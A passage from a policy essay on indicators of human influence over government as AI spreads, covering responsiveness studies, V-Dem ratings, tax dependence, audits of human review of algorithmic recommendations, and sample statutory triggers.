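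In a simpler count, Bashir found that average citizens got their way in 47% of the 185 cases where the two groups took opposite sides. This contradicts the popular summary that the elite almost always wins, but it doesn't establish that average citizens had influence. Policy changed in only a third of all cases, so whichever group opposed change had an advantage. Suppose average citizens opposed change in 60% of the disagreements and change happened a third of the time regardless of their views. They would win 53% of the disagreements without influencing any of them.

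The newest challenge is from Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. It concerns a different part of Gilens's work, in which he looked only at policies where support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. These invented figures show how it can happen, assuming equal numbers of policies in each row:

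| Policies | Low-income support | Affluent support | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent are keener | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The affluent are keener | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The affluent are less keen | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The affluent are less keen | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Within each pair of rows, adoption rises by 10 points when low-income support rises by 20 points. Across all four rows, low-income support seems irrelevant, because policies pass 30% of the time whether 20%, 40% or 60% of low-income people support them. Adoption still rises from 20% to 30% to 40% as affluent support increases.

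Two explanations fit these figures equally well. Legislators may follow only the affluent, and low-income support may rise with adoption within each pair only because the two groups' opinions rise together. Or legislators may respond equally to both groups, while something else gives a 10-point advantage to policies that the affluent like more. Enns concludes that the groups' preferences are too closely correlated in this data to tell which is right, so he doesn't claim that the groups have equal influence.

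The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes politically, in an exchange he published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026). Policies that the affluent like more than the poor do are still more likely to pass, which sounds close to the original story. Enns replied that this isn't clearly an advantage, because it also applies to policies that most affluent people oppose. Gelman thought readers had always understood the claim that politicians listen to the rich as relative, while Enns thought many had taken it literally.

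Enns seems right that nobody has shown average citizens to have zero influence, but his argument doesn't settle how much more influence richer people have. The data also don't measure billionaires' influence. In 2022, a family income of about $155,000 was enough to reach the 90th percentile, and two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together.

When Enns analysed the public as a whole, policy followed its views even after he accounted for interest groups. The coefficients for the public (3.11) and business groups (2.37) were not statistically distinguishable. This comparison may be more useful for tracking human influence than one between income groups, since the concern is whether policy still follows people at all.

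Comparing countries in this way would be hard. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, reports that published gaps in responsiveness between income groups are smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies, contrary to what theory predicts.

### Why a responsiveness study takes years

Gilens and Page waited four years after each survey to see whether policy had changed. A similar study of a survey question asked in December 2026 could not record its result until December 2030. Researchers also have to work out from laws, budgets and news reports whether the government did what the question described.

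A shorter wait would miss slow legislation, and it wouldn't solve the shortage of cases. The original data contain about 80 questions a year but only about eight disagreements between average citizens and the elite. If average citizens won four of eight disagreements one year and two of eight the next, the drop could easily be due to chance. Combining five years would give about 42 cases, but the margin of error would still be roughly 15 percentage points.

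The results are also biased towards issues that pollsters thought worth asking about. If officials stopped considering an idea, it could disappear from both the surveys and the laws without lowering the score.

Persuasion can also distort responsiveness scores, because a government can make policy match public opinion by changing the opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states much more influence over culture. If states used that influence to win support for their policies, their scores would rise as citizens lost influence.

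### Expert ratings of democracy

Expert ratings arrive much faster. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes new ratings every year for almost every country. About 4,000 experts answer questions such as how freely the press can criticise the government, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question and country.

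Experts use the scale differently, so a strict one may give a 2 where a lenient one gives a 3. To compare their standards, V-Dem has many of them rate several countries, along with short descriptions of invented countries. A statistical model then estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is, gives less weight to the less consistent ones, and produces a score with a margin of uncertainty.

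V-Dem then combines the scores with factual information, such as who has the right to vote. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each between 0 and 1. The calculation takes both a weighted average and a product, and the index is halfway between them. Here is an invented country where the government takes over most of the press:

| Component | Weight in the average | Before | After |
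|---|---|---|---|
| Clean elections | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Freedom of association | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Freedom of expression | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Elected officials | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to vote | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Product | | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| **Index** | | **0.68** | **0.55** |

Multiplying makes the fall larger. V-Dem's researchers multiply because they think free elections are worth less when voters can't read criticism of the government. That is a value judgment, which any composite index requires.

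V-Dem has reported a worldwide decline in democracy for years. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this finding, using indicators that need less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, how large their victories are and whether leaders evade term limits. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the difference is that V-Dem's experts had become gloomier after years of news about threatened democracies. Little and Meng acknowledged another, that leaders had turned to ways of undermining democracy that simple counts miss.

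Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem in 2024. They argued that the supposedly objective indicators also involved choices and covered only part of democracy. They also argued that tests of V-Dem's data gave little sign that its experts had become more pessimistic.

Hungary illustrates why the disagreement is hard to resolve. During the 2010s it held multiparty elections on schedule, while Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the electoral rules and his allies acquired much of the press. A count of elections would not show these changes, and an expert who noticed them would still have to judge how serious they were.

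Expert ratings have been used in official decisions even though they depend on judgment. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency founded in 2004, long used scores from Freedom House, which also relies on expert analysts. To pass the agency's scorecard, a country generally had to reach a minimum score for either political rights or civil liberties. The agency could cite another organization's number, much as a regulator can cite a count of operations.

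V-Dem's index could still miss the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Its elected-officials component measures whether voters choose the country's leaders, directly or through a legislature. It would stay at 1 even if those leaders adopted every recommendation an AI system made.

### Whether the state depends on people's work

Finance ministries already have most of the data for a measure of dependence, the share of public revenue that comes from taxing work. These invented accounts describe a country before and after a boom in AI profits:

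| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on wages | 280 | 280 |
| Social security contributions | 250 | 250 |
| Taxes on spending | 250 | 250 |
| Taxes on company profits | 100 | 600 |
| Other | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,500** |
| **Share from taxing work** | **53%** | **35%** |

Workers pay exactly as much as before, but the government would lose a smaller part of its revenue if they stopped.

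To calculate the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work, statisticians have to separate taxes on wages from taxes on dividends and business profits, which income tax also covers. In the United States, personal income taxes and payroll taxes raised about 84% of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, but the share from work was lower. People also use their wages to pay taxes on spending, so a government that replaced an income tax with a sales tax would appear to depend less on workers even if the same people paid the same amount. Like labour's share of income, the figure can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

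Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about taxes with the example of "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking citizens for much, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences.

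Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the effect began only around the end of the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries and received far more of it.

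If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI profits on a state depends on who collects them. Profits that a state couldn't tax would not free it from relying on its citizens, although they could leave it poor or dependent on the companies instead. Oil revenue may also be a weak guide to what AI revenue would do in France or Canada, because it may do more to keep autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

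Jonathan Weigel (2020) provides more direct evidence about taxes from a field experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods to visit first in a property tax campaign. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This supports the idea that taxing people leads them to demand a say in government. The experiment did not test whether people who have long had a say would give it up if they were no longer taxed.

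Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people came to live on payments from the state, the state would gain leverage over them. Judging by pensioners, this need not happen quickly. Many get most of their income from the government, yet politicians rarely dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers. Their influence still depends on elections that can remove a government, so a fall in the state's dependence on people for revenue would be most worrying if elections were also becoming less effective.

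### Human sign-off and override rates

The simplest measure of whether officials make decisions themselves is the sign-off rate, the share of decisions that a person approves. Suppose a benefits agency's software recommends refusing a claim but can't send the letter until a clerk clicks "approve". The sign-off rate is then 100% by design, whether the clerk spends an hour on the file or two seconds. An agency that wants to show human control therefore has an incentive to add such a button.

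European data protection law gives agencies another reason to involve a person, because it restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators say the human involvement must be meaningful, which is much harder to check than whether someone clicked a button. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make flawed systems look acceptable.

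Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 laboratory study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to report the same events noticed only 59%.

Agencies could publish an override rate, the share of recommendations that officials change. The known figures are often low:

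- In Poland, job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of the results.
- In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that an abusive partner will strike again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases, although they could raise it.

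As in companies, a low override rate may only mean that the computer is usually right. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, a 5% override rate could come from perfect reviewers or from ones who reject 5% of recommendations at random.

Officials don't always defer to algorithms. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, apparently because they had other information about the families. In experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. So an agency has to test its reviewers to find out how careful they are.

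### Testing the reviewers

An auditor could plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. For example, an agency's reviewers might receive 10,000 test files that look like ordinary cases, with the computer's recommendation wrong in 400 of them.

| Computer's recommendation | Reviewers change it | Reviewers approve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Right | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |
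| **Total** | **216** | **9,784** | **10,000** |

A person dealt with every file, so the agency could truthfully report 100% human review. The override rate is 2.2%, which might suggest that the computer is nearly always right. But reviewers caught only 120 of the 400 wrong recommendations, so effective review is

120 / 400 = 30%

With 400 planted errors, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. If the agency made a million decisions a year and the computer was wrong in 2% of them, reviewers performing at this level would let through 14,000 of the 20,000 wrong decisions.

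An agency should publish both the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change, which is the second row of the table. Otherwise, it could raise its score by telling staff to reject more files. A reviewer who rejected 30% of all files without opening them would also catch about 120 of the planted errors, but would wrongly change about 2,880 correct recommendations.

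Airports already test people in this way. Screening machines insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the operator notices. American investigators have also tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints, and ABC News reported in 2015 that human screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 attempts.

The test can still overstate an agency's performance. Reviewers who know that an audit is under way may work harder, so the test files have to arrive unannounced over several months. People also miss rare things more often. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of those that appeared in 1% of them. If 4% of the test files contain errors but only 0.5% of real ones do, reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the errors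 in real files than in the test.

Someone outside the agency would need to choose the files and make sure that no test decision reached a real claimant. They would also need to record whether reviewers could correct the errors they noticed, since a clerk may need a supervisor's permission to do so. If the reviewers used a second AI system to find the first one's mistakes, a score of 95% might measure that system's performance more than the reviewers' own.

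The audit works only for decisions with a known right answer. An investigator can plant a housing benefit refusal that breaks the rules, but can't plant a wrong recommendation about whether to build a motorway or raise the pension age. For decisions like these, an auditor could at least record who drafted the options a minister saw and how often she asked for others. If she always picks from three options drafted by an AI system, the system has largely determined her decisions, even though she makes the final choice.

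## Which features a human-influence indicator would need

A record of who drafted a minister's options could help a journalist or a parliamentary committee, but nobody could attach a legal duty to it. Other measures come closer to supporting one. The table below compares eight of them on the four features that are supposed to make a measure usable in law. The last column is based on public sources. The entries in the other columns are judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

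"Known early" means known before the activity a rule would govern. "Single value" means two officials who follow the same definition would get the same figure.

| Measure | Known early | Single value | Outside checking | Hard to game | Fixed legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Training cost at market prices | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Passed in New York, then replaced |
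| Time horizon | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | None found |
| GDP | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unemployment trigger | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Wellbeing dashboard | No | No | Partly | Partly | Duties to report only |
| Labour's share of income | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | None found |
| Audited human review | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | None found |

Compute gets "partly" for outside checking because a supplier's records could confirm a developer's figure, but no regulator appears to have used them. Heim and Koessler count what is possible in principle, and by that standard compute has all four features. Labour's share gets "partly" for a single value because official series differ in both level and trend.

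### Whether the features explain adoption

How early a metric is known does little to explain whether lawmakers adopt it. GDP and the unemployment trigger both have fixed legal consequences, although statisticians publish them late and revise GDP for years. New York replaced training cost with revenue, even though training cost was known as early as compute. Whether outsiders can check a metric explains just as little, since lawmakers adopted compute before anyone had a routine for verifying it.

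Producing a single value is the only feature that matches which measures were adopted, but it isn't enough to get a measure adopted. Compute, GDP and the unemployment trigger each produce one, while time horizons and wellbeing dashboards don't. The Human Development Index is also a single number, yet it has never had much legal force. A rule can also use several measures if it specifies how to combine them, as the UN's list of least developed countries does with three, and that list has firm consequences.

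The match between features and adoption could be a coincidence. Five measures have clear outcomes, leaving out training cost, whose record is mixed. If features had no effect on adoption and a coin toss decided whether each measure had a given feature, that feature would match all five outcomes once in 32 tries. With four features, the chance of at least one match is about 12%. Adding an owner, a waiting user, a crisis, a precedent, industry support and light duties makes ten possible explanations and raises the chance to about 27%. The real chance is probably higher, because anyone who rates these measures already knows which ones succeeded.

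Circumstances may also have helped compute thresholds. The thresholds applied to almost nobody at first and had some industry support, including Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. A measure with the same four features that imposed costs on ten thousand firms would have had many more opponents. Nobody has tried one, so we can't tell whether the features would have been enough on their own.

Cases where the measure stayed the same but the outcome changed are more informative. Newsom vetoed one bill with a threshold of 10^26 and signed another. New Zealand wrote wellbeing reports into law under one government and removed them under the next. Arizona had no working trigger based on its total unemployment rate in December 2020, although federal law offered every state the same one. In each case something other than the measure's features made the difference, so those features can't guarantee adoption,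 though they may still help.

### What studies of more cases add

Lehtonen, Sébastien and Bauler (2016) observe in *The multiple roles of sustainability indicators in informational governance* that the literature has concentrated overwhelmingly on improving indicators' technical quality and has neglected their role in policy. According to CORDIS, the POINT project concluded after twelve studies that no single factor could explain an indicator's influence. Direct use was most common where a policy already had binding, monitored goals. Even then, use did not guarantee influence. Swedish officials knew and cited their national transport indicators, but the researchers could not trace any policy change directly to the indicators.

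*When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior?* (Parks and Masaki, 2017) draws on a larger sample, a survey of 1,788 officials in low- and middle-income countries. The officials rated the influence of 103 assessments of government performance, including the World Bank's Doing Business index. Assessments had more influence when the assessed government took part, and this effect was about 70% larger for assessments that also compared countries. Assessments from international bodies had more influence than those from single governments or private groups. Whether an assessment was public made little consistent difference.

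Parks and Masaki also found that assessments of inputs had less influence than assessments of outcomes. The success of compute, an input metric, may not contradict this, because an official choosing reforms wants to know whether conditions have improved, while someone drafting an AI law needs to know which companies it covers. The survey also relied on officials' own impressions, and people may overrate an assessment they helped produce.

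*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) examined the US government's annual report on human trafficking, which grades other countries' efforts against it. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and those on its "watch list" were also more likely to do so. Kelley and Simmons suggest that a bad grade can give campaigners at home an argument, embarrass the officials responsible, or worry investors and other governments. They expect an indicator to create the most pressure when a respected body publishes it widely and regularly, and when it compares countries and draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The United States can also withhold some aid from countries with the lowest grade, so fear of losing aid may have contributed to the changes in law.

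An indicator can gain this kind of influence even if it can be gamed. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons argue that the World Bank used Doing Business to gain considerable influence over business regulation worldwide. Georgia rose from 137th to 18th in four years and advertised its rise in the international press. Yet the Bank abandoned the index after its own staff altered the data.

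A metric doesn't seem to need expert consensus before lawmakers adopt it either. Two years after compute first appeared in a binding rule, Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, knew of no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy.

### What each use requires

A measure can impose a duty on a firm or agency, start an automatic public response such as a payment, or serve as a published warning. The entries below are again judgments. "Necessary" means necessary for the rule to work. Lawmakers can adopt a rule that doesn't work, as New York City did with its hiring law.

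| Use | When the value must be available | Single value | Outside checking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on a firm or agency | Before it has to comply | Necessary, or a fixed way to combine several | Necessary | Necessary |
| Automatic public response | While the response can still help | Necessary, or a fixed way to combine several | Necessary | Necessary |
| Published warning | Before somebody makes the relevant decision | Helpful | Necessary | Helpful |

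A duty also requires a measure the regulated party can control. A developer chooses how much compute to use, and an agency decides how many files each reviewer handles. No company or ministry controls labour's share of national income, so a law can't fairly punish them when it falls.

To make a public response automatic, the legislature has to choose the response beforehand and decide when it ends. Two proposals from 2026 do part of this. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) relays an Axios report that Senator Brian Schatz had drafted a bill to start "an automatic, whole of government response" if national unemployment passed 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Fortune (2026) describes a House bill from Sara Jacobs and others that would tax major AI companies, raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbed, and use the money to create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

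Neither trigger depends on why people lost their jobs, which avoids the problem that made New York's layoff checkbox useless. But unemployment has stayed above 5.5% for two quarters during or soon after every American recession since 1970, and AI caused none of them. This hardly matters if the response helps unemployed people, who need help whatever the cause, but a higher tax on AI companies could make them pay for a recession that began in the housing market.

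Anthropic's economic policy framework takes a different approach, sorting policies into tiers by how much AI disrupts the economy. Somebody has to judge whether the next tier's policies are needed. Whoever decides can consider causes, as officials do when they interpret the EU's imbalance scoreboard, but experience with that scoreboard also shows that officials rarely use a severe power when its use is optional.

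The case for judgment is strongest where the right response is unclear. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses long-term scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share of income. Two of these scenarios could produce the same labour share but very different tax revenues, so a government that committed itself to one response could choose the wrong one.

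A published warning has the lightest requirements, because its readers can still weigh the evidence. It needs a publisher they trust and a fixed timetable. The findings on participation create a difficulty, because a government that helps assess itself may take the result more seriously but can also press for a better grade. One compromise would be to let governments correct factual errors and comment on the method before publication, but leave the grade to an international body.

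### A baseline in place of a release date

A compute rule can apply before anyone releases a model. Human influence over an economy has no release date, so an indicator of it can't be early in the same sense. The best substitute is for a legislature to agree on the rule before anyone knows the indicator's future values. The rule would specify the data series, the baseline, how large a fall matters, how long the fall must last and who has to act.

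Agreeing on a baseline should be easier before human influence falls than after, because nobody can yet be sure who would gain from a particular one. People would also write the rule while they still had the influence to pass it.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a rule applies. By late 2025, labour's share of American business income was about ten percentage points below its post-war average. A rule triggered by a four-point fall would already apply if the fall were measured from that average, but not if it were measured from 2025. Experts can't settle the choice by finding the dangerous level because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, nobody has ever seen a modern society that didn't rely on people's participation.

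Comparing each year with the average of the previous ten would avoid the choice of a fixed baseline, but it would miss the slow change that this indicator is meant to detect. If labour's share fell by half a point every year, it would always be only 2.75 points below that average, because the middle of the ten-year period is five and a half years back. A four-point trigger would never apply, although the share would have dropped by ten points after 20 years.

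An indicator also needs to be published at the right time of year. CORDIS reports that in 2009 the European Commission's central office prepared its progress report on sustainable development with only preliminary data, before Eurostat had published the indicators. A warning about human influence should come out a month or two before a government writes its budget.

### A sample trigger for labour's share

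A law on labour's share might read as follows:

1. By 30 September each year, the national statistics office must publish labour's share of business income for the previous calendar year.
2. The baseline is the average share for 2016 to 2025. If the office changes its method, it must recalculate the baseline by the new method.
3. If the share is at least four percentage points below the baseline for two calendar years in a row, the office must notify the legislature on the day it publishes the second figure.
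4. Within 180 days of that notice, the legislature must vote on whether to make the payment in Schedule 1 to every adult resident.
5. If the legislature has not voted by then, the payment begins. It ends when the share has been within two points of the baseline for two years in a row.

The second clause prevents a revision to GDP from setting off the trigger. Most warnings fail because legislatures can avoid a decision by doing nothing, and the fifth clause prevents that. The gap between four points and two stops the payment from switching on and off when the share stays close to the threshold.

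The first weakness is attribution, because labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The American share had fallen far enough by about 2010 to meet a four-point test against its post-war average, so taxpayers who had agreed to share the gains from AI would have been paying for something else. The legislature could ask the statistics office to isolate AI's contribution, but that would bring back the expert judgment that a trigger is meant to avoid. The legislature would probably do better to choose a response that makes sense whatever the cause, as this payment might.

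The trigger would also be slow. If the share dropped sharply at the start of 2028 and stayed down, the office would publish the second low figure in September 2030, and the payment could begin as late as 29 March 2031. That delay is tolerable for a decline over decades but far too long for a sudden loss of jobs, which an unemployment trigger would detect much sooner.

Some economists would expect the law never to apply. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that AI would erode the tax base only if labour's share fell dramatically and persistently over many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers will find other work. If ITIF is right, the trigger would be a small burden, since it would require only an annual statistic. People who disagree about the forecast could therefore still agree on the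 rule if they trusted it not to give false alarms.

Responsibility for acting is harder to secure. The law assigns it to the legislature, but a later majority could repeal the law before any payments began, when nobody would lose money they were already receiving. New Zealand's wellbeing duties were easy to abolish for the same reason. The payment also replaces income without restoring influence, and it would make residents more dependent on the government. A legislature that cared mainly about influence might prefer to give people voting shares in companies.

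### A sample trigger for human review

An audit of human review suits a duty better, because it measures something an agency controls. A law might read:

1. This law applies to any agency that puts a computer's recommendation in a claimant's file before an official decides the claim.
2. Each year the public auditor must place 400 test files with wrong recommendations and 9,600 with right ones among the agency's ordinary work, without notice.
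3. The agency fails if officials correct fewer than 70% of the wrong recommendations or change more than 1% of the right ones. An agency that refuses claims without any official involved also fails.
4. From 30 days after it fails until it passes a new audit, the agency may refuse a claim only if an official has decided it without seeing the recommendation.
5. Anyone whose claim the agency refused in the year before it failed may ask for a new decision on the same terms.

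The first clause depends on what is in the file, which an auditor can check in the computer's records. It avoids New York City's mistake of making coverage depend on how much weight an employer says it gives a tool. Without the second sentence of clause 3, an agency could escape the law by removing all its reviewers.

Chance would produce some false alarms. An agency whose officials catch 72% of wrong recommendations would still score below 70% on 400 test files about one year in six. If the legislature lowered the pass mark to 66%, that agency would almost never fail by bad luck, but an agency with a true rate of 68%, below the standard the legislature wanted, would pass about four times in five. More test files would allow a pass mark closer to 70%, but they would also take more of officials' time. At 20 minutes a file, 10,000 files already take up about two years of one official's working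 time.

Attribution is easier than with labour's share, because the agency is responsible for its reviewers whatever the reason they miss errors. The audit would not show whether reviewers miss them because they trust the computer too much or because they have too many files. An agency could find out by giving some reviewers more time and comparing the results.

The most serious problem is that, as the computer improves, officials who only just pass the audit can add more mistakes than they correct. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year and the computer is wrong in 0.5% of them. These officials would correct 3,500 of its 5,000 mistakes but add almost 10,000 new ones by changing 1% of its right recommendations. With these pass marks, review makes decisions less accurate overall once the computer's error rate falls below about 1.4%, and an agency could then truthfully tell the legislature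 that the law was hurting claimants.

The legislature would have to decide whether human control is worth some loss of accuracy. It may well not be for routine claims, where people might keep more influence by writing the eligibility rules and hearing appeals. In that case, a high score on this audit would be a poor measure of human influence, and the law would need a different one.

The law relies on an auditor to act, and the agency's minister can't dismiss the auditor or cut their funding. Clause 5 adds a second safeguard by giving claimants a right they would notice losing. This gives them a reason to defend the law, as weekly payments give recipients a reason to defend Extended Benefits. Seaford similarly recommends that designers of indicators identify potential users who have power, tailor the indicator to their needs and try to entrench its use.

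### Whether measurement would displace what nobody can measure

Critics can object that officials would protect the measured part of human influence and neglect the rest. For example, an agency might reach 85% on the review audit while an AI system drafted all its policies, and ministers could cite the score as proof that people were in charge.

CORDIS reports that indicators with clear numerical targets became more influential in the POINT studies but could reduce the influence of indicators without them. Still, indicators of gender equality and regional development in Sweden stimulated debate without such targets. The project also described a "paradox of conservatism", in which the more directly officials use an indicator, the less likely fundamental policy changes become. Some Danes interviewed about water pollution worried that long-standing agreement on goals and indicators had closed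 the system to new knowledge. Change eventually came from an EU directive rather than Danish politics.

The objection is a good reason to keep the stakes of any one measure modest, but it does little to justify measuring nothing. Governments that lack a measure of human influence still have GDP, and they already give the unmeasured parts of influence less weight. Seaford notes that economic goals tend to take priority over social and environmental ones even when governments adopt both.

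The Danish case suggests that letting somebody outside the system force a review would be a partial remedy. A law could make each measure expire after, say, eight years unless the legislature renews it, and require an independent panel to report beforehand on what the measure has missed. The panel could describe things that have no score, such as who drafts ministers' options. However, a government that disliked the measure could let it lapse.

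### If AI systems run the statistics office

Another objection is that the offices that measure human influence may hand over their own work to AI. This has begun in a small way at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses software to assign most of the codes that describe injuries in its survey of workplace accidents. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work at a speed and scale that people can't closely oversee. A statistics office with a shrinking budget would have the same reasons as a company to use them.

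Automation could make the figures more accurate, but people could then end up relying on AI systems to measure how much they rely on AI systems, with no independent way to notice an error. The risk depends on which tasks the office automates. Software that sorts a million survey answers under a definition written by people is less worrying than software that also chooses the definition.

People can check a large automated system with a small sample. If software had wrongly altered 1% of an office's records, a person who compared 300 random records with the original answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This check would take a few days. The office could also plant known errors, as in the audit of human review, and publish anonymised data so that universities could recalculate the results.

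Comparing records would not expose a bad assumption, such as an unreasonable way of dividing a plumber's income between her work and her van. Recalculation is not independent if the university uses the same AI model as the office. At least one check therefore has to use a method that people can carry out and understand themselves. Audited human review could meet this condition, because a few trained people can prepare 400 wrong files and count how many of them officials correct. Labour's share can't fully meet it. People can easily do the final division, but no group could recalculate business income by hand, because the figure depends on surveys and tax records from millions of firms.
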